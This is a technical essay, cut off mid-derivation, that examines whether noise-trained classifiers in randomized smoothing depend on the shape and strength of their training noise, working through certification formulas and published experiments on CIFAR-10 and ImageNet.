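# Train-test noise mismatch in randomized smoothing: does a noise-trained classifier depend on the noise it was trained with?

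## How randomized smoothing uses noise twice

Randomized smoothing builds image classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the image slightly. It runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network, on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Developers usually train the network on noisy images too, so that it can cope with the noisy copies later. The noise used in training need not match the noise added to the copies. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that accuracy was highest when the two matched, and took this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the particular noise it was trained with.

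Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them but a person notices no change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers find these images with much the same gradient methods that train the network. Defences against one kind of attack have tended to fail against the next, so researchers are interested in a proof that covers every sufficiently small alteration at once.

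### The vote and the certificate

Write f for the base classifier, the network that labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + δ) = c), with δ drawn from the test noise.

The probability is the vote share of label c. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so both prediction and certification use sampling to estimate it.

The prediction procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) labels n noisy copies of an image, counts the votes, and tests whether the winner's lead over the runner-up is too large to attribute to chance. It returns the winner if so and abstains otherwise. Prediction takes relatively little computation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, using 100 copies at a noise strength of 0.25 took 0.15 seconds per image and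 led to abstentions on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, abstentions fell to 1%.

Certification needs more copies and goes as follows.

1. Label a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent label as a guess at the winner.
2. Label a large fresh batch (100,000) and count the votes for that label.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound p on the label's true vote share. The bound may be too high with probability at most 0.001.
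4. If p is above 1/2, return the label together with a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

For Gaussian test noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and 84,400 of the 100,000 copies get the label "ship". The lower bound p is then about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 0.99, and R is about 0.50, so no change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.50 can change the smoothed label. A change of length 0.50 could shift one colour value by half its range, or a thousand colour values by about 4 steps out of 255 each.

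The proof shows where training noise can matter. Suppose an adversary moves the image by v. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by v, but the regions that f assigns to each label don't change. The proof assumes only that the winning label holds at least a share p of the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, the least favourable f with that property has a flat boundary perpendicular to v. In this worst case, the winner's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖v‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of length 0.3 leaves "ship" with at least 65% of the votes, and a move of 0.5 lowers the guaranteed share to 50%.

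Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot yield a larger radius, because for any longer move, the answer changes for some base classifier with the same vote share. Sampling also limits the radius. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

### Noise strength and noise shape

Gaussian noise is only one option. Yang and colleagues derived radii for more than a dozen families of distributions, and to compare them they needed a common measure of size. They used

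σ² = E[‖δ‖²]/d,

where d is the number of pixel values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes). So σ, the noise strength, is the root mean square size of the noise per pixel. For Gaussian noise it is just the standard deviation. Noise shape is whatever remains free once σ is fixed.

Three noise shapes are common. Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails, so it leaves more pixels almost untouched and changes a few drastically. Uniform noise stays within fixed limits, where every value is equally likely. The table compares all three at σ = 0.5. Its last two columns use the radius formulas that Yang and colleagues list for alterations measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm). These formulas are simple for all three shapes: σΦ⁻¹(p) for Gaussian, −(σ/√2)·ln(2(1−p)) for Laplace,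 and 2√3·σ(p − 1/2) for uniform noise.

| Noise shape | Noise on each pixel at σ = 0.5 | Pixels changed by less than 0.1 | Pixels changed by more than 1.5 | ℓ1 radius at p = 0.84 | ℓ1 radius at p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | standard deviation 0.5 | 16% | 0.3% | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | scale parameter 0.35 | 25% | 1.4% | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Uniform | between −0.87 and 0.87 | 12% | none | 0.59 | 0.85 |

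Noise distributions of equal strength can give different certificates. Uniform noise, for example, gives the largest ℓ1 radius when the vote is moderately confident and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous.

The test noise and the vote share determine the radius in every row. Yang and colleagues state the condition for an arbitrary noise distribution. The other labels might win in any region of space that holds a share 1 − p of the noise cloud. Shifting the cloud by v can raise that share. If no permitted v raises it to one half for any such region, the label does not change.

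This is easy to check by hand for uniform noise. The cloud is a cube with sides of length 2λ, where λ = √3·σ. Moving it a distance r along one pixel axis puts a fraction r/(2λ) of its volume outside the original cube, so the other labels' combined probability can rise by at most that much. That probability starts at 1 − p, so it cannot reach one half before r = 2λ(p − 1/2), which is the formula above.

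### Why the network needs noise in training

The proof works for any f, but a useful radius requires a high vote share for the correct label, which an ordinary network rarely produces. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed standard networks without any preparation and compared them with networks trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, the standard network reached about 10% accuracy on unaltered test images, no better than guessing among the ten classes, against 77% for the noise-trained one. Each figure is for the noise strength that gave that network its best certified result at radius 0.25, so the strength may differ between the two. On ImageNet the decline was more gradual. The standard network reached 49% against 70% with noise strengths chosen for radius 0.25, 12% against 70% for radius 0.5, and 0% against 62% for radius 1.0.

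Cohen and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a sample of Gaussian noise is almost never close to the centre of the distribution. Its typical length is σ√d, which for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 is about 28, more than fifty times the radius of 0.50 in the worked example. Noisy and natural images therefore occupy practically separate parts of the space, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on one kind to classify the other correctly.

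The usual remedy is noise augmentation. At each training step the computer adds fresh noise to the image, keeps the label y unchanged, and adjusts the network to reduce

L(x, y) = −log F_y(x + δ), with δ drawn from the training noise,

where F_y is the probability that the network assigns to y. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, applied to noisy images.

Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the correct label's vote share directly, but each vote is all or nothing and so provides no gradient to follow. Cohen and colleagues replace the hard vote with the network's probability F_y, which gives log E[F_y(x + δ)]. Because the logarithm is concave, this is at least E[log F_y(x + δ)], which is minus the expected loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the log vote share. Because the expectation is over the training noise, the argument supports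 a high vote share under that noise but doesn't show what happens under other noise.

Yang and colleagues got their best results from a different training scheme, stability training, which trains the network to classify the clean image and penalizes it when its output on a noisy copy differs from its output on the clean one. This scheme also draws its noise from some distribution, so the training noise can still differ from the test noise.

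### What a mismatch can and cannot break

The radius formula does not include the training noise. Training noise affects the classifier f, which determines the vote share, and the certification procedure measures that share under the test noise. A mismatch between the two noises can therefore greatly reduce accuracy and radius, but it cannot make a certificate false.

Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the lower bound on the correct label's vote share is 0.95 for a network trained with matched noise and 0.60 for one trained with mismatched noise. The certified radii are then 0.82 and 0.13. Both are valid, but the second is much less useful. If the share drops below one half, the procedure abstains or certifies some other label. Random sampling gives each certificate at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the training noise does not add to it.

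Drawing the copies from one distribution and using the radius formula of another is a different kind of mismatch, and it would invalidate the guarantee. With Laplace copies and p = 0.84, the Gaussian formula would give an ℓ1 radius of 0.50, but the proof supports only 0.40. When Yang and colleagues rotated the images or the noise in side experiments, they compared only accuracies, because their bounds no longer necessarily applied.

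A valid certificate guarantees that the label stays constant within the radius, but not that the label is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified at a given radius. Cullen and colleagues stress that a wrong label, or an image that an attacker has already altered, can also receive a certificate. Their example is a classifier that gives the same label a share of 0.75 on every input, so it certifies every input and is mostly wrong. The unprepared CIFAR-10 network may have been a milder case. It was right on only about 10% of images, yet its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 7%. A network that favours one label under noise, whatever the picture shows, would produce that pattern, although these two figures don't prove that this network did so.

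### Clean accuracy and single-copy accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius zero is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on images that no adversary has altered. Papers call this clean accuracy or standard accuracy. The word "clean" can mislead, because it describes the test image before the procedure adds noise, and the base classifier receives the image only after that.

Clean accuracy falls as the test noise gets stronger, even when the network is trained with noise of the same strength. With matched Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 83% at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. But stronger noise allows larger certified radii. At radius 1.0, the networks with σ of 0.25 or less certified no images, while those with σ of 0.50 and 1.00 each certified 22%.

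Single-copy accuracy is the share of individual noisy images that the base classifier labels correctly, before any vote. It can differ widely from clean accuracy. If the correct label gets 60% of the votes on every test image, single-copy accuracy is 60% and clean accuracy is 100%. If it gets all the votes on half the images and loses 45% to 55% on the rest, single-copy accuracy is 72.5% and clean accuracy is 50%. Voting therefore hides some of the damage from a noise mismatch. When the correct label's vote share falls from 95% to 60%, the prediction stays the same, but single-copy accuracy and the radius both fall.

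### Two questions about matching

"Is matched noise best?" can mean "Which test noise works best for a given trained model?" or "Which training noise works best for a given test noise?" These questions can have different answers, as a small table of invented clean accuracies shows.

| | Weak test noise | Strong test noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on weak noise | 80% | 40% |
| Trained on strong noise | 75% | 60% |

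In each column, the model trained on the test noise is more accurate, with 80% against 75% on weak noise and 60% against 40% on strong noise. But in the bottom row, the model trained on strong noise is more accurate on weak noise (75%) than on its own (60%), because weak noise hides less of the picture. That helps every model, including one trained on different noise. Fixing σ removes the most obvious imbalance of this kind, but two noise shapes of equal strength could still differ in how hard they make the image to recognise.

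The column question matters in practice to someone who has chosen a test noise for its certificate and can train a network for it. The row question arises when the network already exists, and it bears more directly on how specialised that network has become, provided the test noises are about equally hard. Certified accuracies are directly comparable only in the column question, where all the models share one radius formula.

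The early experiments varied either the test noise or the training noise. Yang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed, changed the shape of the test noise at σ = 0.5, and compared clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues changed the strength of the training noise and compared certified accuracy under Gaussian test noise at σ = 0.50.

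## Experiments that change the shape of the noise

Yang and colleagues ran the main experiment on noise shape, a cross-noise test on CIFAR-10. They trained each network on one noise and tested it on others, always at σ = 0.5. The appendix that reports this test also contains two sets of matched-noise experiments, one comparing network architectures and the other rotating the noise or the images. Both help show where in the network noise shape makes a difference.

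### The cross-noise test

The motive was practical. A certificate is valid whatever noise the network trained on, so a developer could train on one distribution and then smooth with an easier one. The candidate for easier noise was a family of distributions with density proportional to

(‖δ‖/λ)^(−j) · exp(−(‖δ‖/λ)²),

where λ sets the scale. At j = 0 this is Gaussian noise. Raising j moves probability towards zero, so that more of the copies are almost clean, and Yang and colleagues thought a network might find such noise easier to "de-noise". At a fixed σ the remaining copies must then carry more noise, which the next section works out.

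The exponent j has little effect until it is very large. In a closely related family, with 3,072 colour values per image, certified radii hardly changed at j = 2,972 but were much smaller at j = 3,070. Yang and colleagues found that concentrating probability at zero only reduced the radius for a given vote share. So even if the new test noise had raised vote shares, the gain would first have had to offset this reduction.

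For every noise in the experiment, a model's clean accuracy was highest when the test noise was the one it had trained on. Yang and colleagues concluded that the classifier's de-noising process is "quite reliant on the properties of the noise" used in training.

Their general set-up for CIFAR-10, which presumably applies to this test too, used a Wide ResNet 40-2. This is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and it has 40 layers and twice the basic number of channels. They trained it with noise augmentation for 120 passes through the training images, in batches of 128. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve.

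Noise of strength 0.5 is heavy for CIFAR-10 images. The released code standardises them using a standard deviation of about 0.20 for colour values, so the noise is about two and a half times as large as the variation in the images themselves. A change in the shape of the noise is also easy to detect in principle at this strength. Gaussian noise exceeds the uniform limit of ±0.87 on about 8% of colour values, or some 250 values per image, and training on uniform noise never includes noise values that large.

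### What the accuracies measure

Yang and colleagues report "clean testing accuracy" for the cross-noise test but don't define it there. It is very probably the accuracy of a vote over 64 noisy copies of each image, rather than accuracy on single copies. Their released test script labels 64 noisy copies of each image and scores the most common label, with no option to abstain. In their rotation experiments, they also count an image as correct when the smoothed classifier g returns the right label.

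Voting hides part of the damage, so a small difference can understate it. If the correct label has a vote share of 60% and a single rival has the rest, a vote of 64 noisy copies still returns the correct label about 95% of the time.

The sizes of the differences are a bigger problem, because the paper presents the accuracies only in a chart. Neither the caption nor the text gives a value or lists the noises. The numbers aren't in the released scripts either, and the repository excludes the file types in which the test script saves its results. Matched noise would rank first whether a mismatch lowered accuracy by one percentage point or thirty, so the ranking alone cannot justify the word "quite".

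Yang and colleagues mention no repeated runs or error bars, and their training script sets no random seed. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty, with a standard error of about half a percentage point for an accuracy near 66% on 10,000 images. Random variation in training matters less here, because the comparison tests the same trained network under each noise, and an unlucky training run would tend to lower its accuracy under all of them. Such variation would matter more in a comparison of different networks under the same test noise.

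Repeating part of the test would take little computation. Yang and colleagues list downloadable CIFAR-10 networks for σ = 0.5, trained on Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, and the test script lets the user choose the test noise separately from the network. Testing all nine combinations of network and noise, with 64 noisy copies of each of 10,000 images, would mean labelling fewer than six million copies. Certifying every test image for one combination, at 100,000 copies each, takes a billion.

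### What the ranking settles

For every training noise, the model reportedly has higher clean accuracy when tested on that noise than on any other test noise.

Every model in the table does best on the noise it was trained with, so the highest accuracy comes from a matched pair. A developer who can choose both noises, and who cares only about clean accuracy, gains nothing by training with one of the experiment's noises and testing with another.

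Every model was most accurate on the noise it was trained with, so the training noise must have affected the networks in some way. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that noise shapes differ only in how much of the picture they hide. If that were true, every model would have been most accurate on the noise that hides the least.

What the ranking does not settle is the best training noise for a given test noise. The following accuracies are invented to show why.

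| Invented clean accuracies | Tested on noise A | Tested on noise B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on noise A | 66% | 62% |
| Trained on noise B | 68% | 72% |

Each model does best on its own noise, as Yang and colleagues reported. But a developer who has to certify with noise A would do better to train on noise B, because the model trained on noise B gets 68% on noise A and the model trained on noise A gets only 66%. This could happen if noise B made it easier for the network to learn good features and most of those features still worked under noise A.

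If each model does best on its own noise, matched training must win in at least one column of the table. The two matched accuracies then have a larger sum than the two mismatched ones, as they do here (138 against 130). The mismatched model therefore can't win in both columns, because that would make the mismatched sum larger.

The same holds with more than two noises. Suppose that for every test noise, some mismatched model did at least as well as the matched one. From any test noise, we can move to the noise that this mismatched model was trained on, treat it as the next test noise, and repeat. With finitely many noises, the path must eventually form a loop. Around the loop, the mismatched accuracies add up to at least as much as the matched ones. But each model in the loop is strictly more accurate on its own noise than on the mismatched one, so the mismatched accuracies must also add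 up to less, which is a contradiction.

On this evidence, matched training is a sensible default, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best choice for any particular test noise. A classifier can also be trained on a mixture of noise distributions, which a later section covers.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the experiment that training and testing with different noises does not improve clean accuracy. This could mean that no other test noise gives a particular model higher accuracy, or that no other training noise gives higher accuracy on a particular test noise. Their next sentence and the chart's caption state only the first claim. If the chart covers every combination of training and test noise, the same data would also show whether the second is true, but they do not report that comparison.

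### Does the network remove the noise?

The measurements don't fully support the phrase "de-noising process". A Wide ResNet has no separate stage that outputs a cleaned image. Somewhere in its layers, the effect of the noise shrinks relative to the features that decide the label, but the cross-noise test measures only the final label.

A mismatch could lower accuracy simply because of batch normalisation. The Wide ResNet uses it to rescale the signals inside the network with averages stored during training. Those signals may have different averages under a new noise, in which case the stored values would no longer fit, even if everything else the network learned still worked.

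Fixing σ gives some protection against this. The first layer only computes weighted sums of pixel values. When the noise values are uncorrelated and average zero, the mean and variance of these sums depend on the noise's strength, not its shape, so the first set of stored averages still fits. Shape can start to matter after the first nonlinear step. Recomputing the stored averages under each test noise and repeating the comparison would show how much of the penalty comes from them. I would guess a modest part at equal strength, but the published accuracies are not enough to tell.

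One of the released scripts comes closer to measuring noise removal itself. It passes 64 noisy copies of an image through a network and records how far apart they are at the last layer before the label. If the network removes the noise, the copies should end up close together. The script tracks this distance during training for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at σ = 1.0, but it tests each network only with the noise it was trained on. Adding a second noise could directly test whether the network fails to remove mismatched noise, or whether the copies still end up close together but in the wrong place.

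### Three noises in three kinds of network

The architecture experiments started instead from the puzzle of why uniform noise had given Yang and colleagues much better ℓ1 certificates than Laplace noise, the previous best choice. The table shows certified accuracies with matched training and test noise, using the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ1 radius | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform |
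| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 59% | 40% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 43% | 26% | 42% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 18% | 14% | 25% |

Uniform noise's lead could come from the radius formula, which at equal σ gives larger radii for vote shares up to roughly 0.93. It could instead come from the network, which might learn better under uniform noise and so produce higher vote shares.

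To separate the two, Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with simpler networks. The simplest was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units, in which every unit of the first layer receives all 3,072 colour values. The next was AlexNet, an early convolutional design. They compared both with the Wide ResNet, again with matched noise.

In the fully connected network, the three noises gave identical clean accuracy at each σ, on both training and test images. Uniform noise gave much higher clean accuracy than the other two with AlexNet, and its advantage was larger still with the Wide ResNet. Its lead in certified accuracy also grew across the three networks, starting from a small lead in the fully connected network. Since clean accuracy was equal there, the radius formula is the natural explanation for that small lead. Yang and colleagues judged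 that much more of the full improvement came from how well the network trains under each noise than from the radius formula.

This shows that noise shapes with equal σ are not equally hard for a convolutional network. The cross-noise test held σ fixed to make the comparison fair, which might have worked for a fully connected network. For a Wide ResNet, it leaves a difference in difficulty, or at least in how much the network can learn. Such an imbalance could make the best training noise differ from the test noise, as in the invented table.

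Networks trained and tested on uniform noise are the most accurate, which makes the cross-noise result somewhat more impressive, provided that uniform noise was among the shapes tested. If uniform noise were easier for any network, those trained on Gaussian or Laplace noise should also have done better on it. They did best on their own noise instead, which suggests that a network has to train on uniform noise to benefit from it.

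The three fully connected networks were equally accurate, each on its own noise, but this doesn't show that they were interchangeable. Two networks that each reach 50% on their own noise might keep that accuracy on each other's noise, or might fall to 20%. They seem more likely to keep it, because sums over thousands of values depend little on the shape of the noise. A first-layer filter in either convolutional network covers only 27 values (three by three pixels in three colours), so its output depends more on that shape. Testing the fully connected networks on each other's noise would check this. If their accuracy didn't drop, reliance on noise shape would be a property of convolutional networks rather than of noise training in general.

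### Rotating the noise or the images

Yang and colleagues then asked why the better architectures favoured uniform noise. They fixed a rotation matrix W, kept it the same during training and testing, and ran the Wide ResNet in two variants:

- rotated images with ordinary noise, Wx + δ
- ordinary images with rotated noise, x + Wδ

The rotation acts on the image's list of 3,072 colour values, not on the picture's orientation. It replaces each value with a weighted mixture of all of them, while keeping every length and angle the same. A rotated image would look like static to a person, and neighbouring pixels would no longer have similar colours. Rotated noise keeps its strength σ, but its values are no longer independent draws from the original distribution.

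With rotated noise, the noise shapes no longer differed in accuracy. With rotated images, uniform noise kept an advantage, but a smaller one than in the ordinary experiment. Yang and colleagues based the comparison on clean training accuracy, which is how often the smoothed classifier was right about training images. This measures how well the network can fit images under each noise and is less direct evidence about new images, although they also charted test accuracy.

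Gaussian noise is a control in the variant with rotated noise. Its distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating it changes nothing, and its accuracy should match the ordinary experiment apart from random variation between training runs. If the other noises then reach the same accuracy as Gaussian noise, uniform noise must have lost its advantage, rather than the Gaussian networks having improved. The likely reason is that rotation mixes thousands of independent values, which makes each resulting value nearly Gaussian (see the section on theory).

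Undoing the rotation in x + Wδ gives W⁻¹x + δ, a rotated image with ordinary noise. Apart from the difference between a rotation and its inverse, the two variants are therefore the same problem in different coordinates. A classifier that could undo any rotation would do equally well on both and show the same gap between noise shapes. The Wide ResNet showed a gap in only one variant, so the difference must come from the network, whose filters and nonlinear steps work on pixels in their original arrangement.

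Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of uniform noise to a synergy between the architecture, the images and the noise. The two variants support each part of this explanation. Scrambling the images weakened the advantage, so the natural arrangement of pixels contributes to it. Scrambling the noise removed the advantage, so the network benefits only when the noise has its simple form at each pixel.

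A more specific version of the claim about reliance is that a convolutional network may learn to exploit the distribution of noise values at individual pixels, such as the hard limits of uniform noise, and lose accuracy when that distribution changes. The rotation experiments used only matched noise, so they don't test whether accuracy falls when the distribution changes. One could test this by training one network on rotated Laplace noise and another on rotated uniform noise, then swapping their test noises. If the swap lowered accuracy without rotation but not with it, the distribution at individual pixels would be the cause of the loss. If the swap still lowered accuracy with rotation, the networks would have to be using some property of the noise that survives rotation.

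## Experiments that change the strength of the noise

A developer who has picked a test strength for the certificate must decide how much noise to train with. Developers usually train at the test strength, which means training a new network for every test strength. Cohen and colleagues took about three days to train one ImageNet network on four graphics processors, so reusing a network at several strengths would save training time. A reusable network would also help systems that choose a test strength separately for each image, which a later section covers.

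### Training strength at a fixed test strength

In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues always trained and tested at the same σ. The exception is in an appendix, where they fixed Gaussian test noise at σ = 0.50 and compared base classifiers trained on Gaussian noise of different strengths. Their plotting script lists training strengths of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 for both CIFAR-10 (110-layer networks) and ImageNet (50-layer networks).

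Certified accuracy was lower when the training noise strength differed from 0.50. Cohen and colleagues write that it "seems to be worse" to train with too little noise than with too much.

As in the cross-noise test on noise shape, the mismatched results appear only as curves in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the accuracy loss. Chance also affects this comparison more, because each curve comes from a different network and the released results contain only one network per training strength. The ImageNet results come from certifying 500 images, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Halving or doubling the noise probably lowers accuracy by more than that, but I wouldn't read much into a small gap between two curves.

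Matched strength came out ahead on both datasets, which gives it some further support because noise of σ = 0.50 hides much of a CIFAR-10 image but fairly little of a larger ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect of size with a photograph of a hummingbird, which is easy to recognise under this noise at 224 by 224 pixels and hard at 56 by 56. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the picture's resolution and also halves the strength of independent noise. Shrinking a 224-pixel photograph in this way to the 32 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would reduce noise of strength 0.50 to about 0.07.

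### Why too much training noise is the safer error

The two errors are unequal because adding independent Gaussian noise of strengths a and b gives Gaussian noise of strength √(a² + b²). If a network was trained at 1.00 and the test noise is 0.50, adding noise of strength 0.87 to every copy before the network labels it raises the total to 1.00, as in training. This correction does not work for a network trained at 0.25, because it would require removing noise.

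The certificate still holds with the extra noise, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier f to be random, and the extra noise can count as part of f. The vote shares are the same as for matched noise at 1.00, but the certified radius is 0.50·Φ⁻¹(p), half the radius for matched noise at 1.00. Certified accuracy at radius r therefore equals the matched accuracy at radius 2r, which Cohen and colleagues tabulate. The table uses their figures to compare the topped-up network with one trained at 0.50, with test noise of 0.50 in every column.

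| Radius | Vote share needed | CIFAR-10, trained at 0.50 | CIFAR-10, trained at 1.00 and topped up | ImageNet, trained at 0.50 | ImageNet, trained at 1.00 and topped up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 66% | 47% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 43% | 22% | 46% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 22% | no figure | 37% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 8% | no figure | 29% | 12% |

The topped-up columns show what a developer can always get from a network trained with too much noise. They differ from the mismatched curves in the chart, for which the network labelled the copies without extra noise. I expect the network to do better without the extra noise, which hides more of the picture, but that isn't guaranteed.

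Training with too little noise can reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, as happened when Salman and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained without noise and not otherwise prepared for it.

Batch normalisation may account for part of the penalty in both directions. A change of strength, unlike a change of shape, causes a mismatch with the stored statistics even in the first batch-normalisation layer. A first-layer filter with weights w turns noise of strength σ into an output with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the filter responds mainly to fine detail, where the noise is much stronger than the image content, then at test noise 0.50 its output's standard deviation is nearly twice the stored value for a network trained at 0.25 and about half the stored value for one trained at 1.00.

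Recomputing the averages would be a useful test here too. If it recovered most of the lost accuracy, the learned features would depend less on noise strength than the curves suggest.

### Separate strengths for training and testing

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, treat the strength of the training noise (α) and the strength of the test noise (β) as separate settings. They ask which α a developer should use once the certificate has fixed β.

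They start from a required radius, for example at least 0.5. Since the radius is βΦ⁻¹(p), a vote share of 84% requires β of about 0.50, while a share of 97.7% would allow β = 0.25. The requirement sets a minimum for β at a given vote share but does not restrict α.

Pal and Sulam judge each choice by its benign risk, which is the share of unaltered inputs that the smoothed classifier labels wrongly, or one minus clean accuracy. Their theorems, which the next section covers, show that training noise helps for some arrangements of the classes and hurts for others. They infer from their experiments that it helps for real images. But they also found that letting α differ from β could improve results on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

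This contradicts the rule that training noise should always be as strong as the test noise. It doesn't show that training noise is unnecessary or that a network can be reused at any noise strength. The improvement depends on choosing α well, and a badly chosen α can be worse than a matched one.

### How far the two results conflict

Cohen and colleagues found lower accuracy when the training and test noise differed in strength, while Pal and Sulam found that some unmatched strengths do better than matched ones. Both can be true, mainly because Cohen and colleagues compared the matched training strength, 0.50, only with 0.25 and 1.00. Their result is equally consistent with a best training strength of 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60.

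The remark about too little noise is weak evidence that the best value is above 0.50. Suppose accuracy rises to a single peak as α increases and falls equally fast on either side. Training at 0.50 beat both alternatives, so the peak must be closer to 0.50 than to 0.25 or 1.00. If training at 1.00 also beat training at 0.25, the peak must be closer to 1.00 than to 0.25. Together, these conditions put the peak between 0.625 and 0.75 if distance is measured as a difference, or between 0.50 and 0.71 if it is measured as a ratio, so that halving and doubling count as equal steps. A lopsided curve could peak elsewhere, and the top-up argument gives some reason to expect one. Training at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 would be an obvious next experiment.

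The measures also differ, but at radius zero certified accuracy is clean accuracy. Sampling makes little difference there because, with 100,000 copies, certification abstains mainly when the winning class's true vote share is within about half a percentage point of one half. If the curves of Cohen and colleagues keep their order down to radius zero, matched strength also gave the highest clean accuracy of the three strengths tried.

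At larger radii, a network with higher clean accuracy can have lower certified accuracy. In the table above, certification requires 84% of the votes at radius 0.5 and 97.7% at radius 1.0. Suppose one network gives the correct label 70% of the votes on 68 of 100 images, another gives it 90% on 64, and both are wrong on the rest. The first has higher clean accuracy (68% against 64%), but at radius 0.5 it certifies none of the images, while the second certifies 64%. A choice of α that improves clean accuracy could therefore reduce certified accuracy.

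Pal and Sulam acknowledge that they don't study the risk under attack. They point out that benign risk is a lower bound on it, since a wrong label on the unaltered image already counts as an error. Better clean accuracy therefore raises the upper bound on certified accuracy, but certified accuracy may not rise with it.

For someone who needs certificates, it is sensible to tune α by training networks at several noise strengths around β and choosing the one with the highest certified accuracy at the required radius on validation images.

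### The length of high-dimensional noise

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a modest change in strength produces noise that training practically never included. The squared length of a Gaussian noise sample in d dimensions is a sum of d squared values, each with mean σ² and standard deviation √2·σ². The sum has mean dσ² and standard deviation √(2d)·σ². Taking the square root gives a typical length of σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2, which doesn't grow with d.

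For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, noise of strength 0.50 has a mean length of about 27.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35. At strength 0.25, the mean is about 13.9 and the standard deviation is 0.18. A cut-off at 18.5 lies 26 standard deviations from both means, and a sample falls on the wrong side with probability below one in 10⁷⁰. The noisy copies of an image at each strength therefore form a thin shell around it, and the two shells barely overlap.

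Cohen and colleagues used this kind of argument to explain why a network trained on natural images need not classify noisy ones correctly. The argument also applies when the training and test noise differ in strength. If the test noise is 0.50, a network trained at 0.25 has almost never been trained on copies with that much noise, and a network trained at 1.00 has almost never been trained on copies with that little, so training does not directly correct how either network classifies the test copies.

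But the separation does not prove that the network will fail. The shells at strengths 0.50 and 0.52 have typical lengths of 27.7 and 28.8. Length alone would identify the strength about 94% of the time, yet few people would expect a network to fail because of a 4% change in noise.

Distance from the training copies doesn't explain failure either. Two independent noise samples in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the Pythagorean theorem gives the distance between them. If a test copy of an image has noise of strength 0.50, a training copy of the same image at that strength is typically √(27.7² + 27.7²) ≈ 39.2 away. A training copy at strength 0.25 is typically √(27.7² + 13.9²) ≈ 31.0 away, so the mismatched training copies are closer to the test copy than the matched ones. A network that handles matched noise well must have learned something more general than which labels belong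 near which training points.

Changing the strength of the noise does no harm to a two-class linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing such a classifier changes none of its predictions. If an image lies at distance D from the boundary, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a noisy copy across it, and this component has standard deviation σ. The correct side therefore gets a vote share of Φ(D/σ), which is above one half for every σ. If sampling error is ignored, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D for every σ. With D = 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers the vote share from 97.7% to 84%, but the label and the radius stay the same.

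At σ = 0.50, the noise sample has length 27.7, but its typical size along any one direction is only 0.50. The length comes from small contributions in thousands of directions, most of which may have little effect on the classifier's output. Real networks can also tolerate some noise without being trained on it, as the ImageNet network of Salman and colleagues did.

Total length can still matter, because a deep network doesn't simply add up its inputs. Many networks, including those of Cohen and colleagues, set negative signals to zero after a filter. Pure noise with standard deviation s then averages about 0.4s instead of zero. Doubling the noise strength doubles this average at every position in the image, so the individual errors no longer cancel and later layers receive a consistent shift that was absent in training. How much harm this does depends on the learned weights, so it can only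 be measured by testing the network.

### When a change of shape is also a change of strength

In the spherical noise that Yang and colleagues considered for their cross-noise test, a larger exponent j moves probability towards zero. Fixing σ sets the root mean square length of the noise to σ√d, but does not set how much the length varies between samples. The calculation below is derived here from the density, not taken from a publication.

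The density at length r falls as r^(−j) · exp(−r²/λ²), and the volume available at that length grows as r^(d−1). The distribution of the length is proportional to their product,

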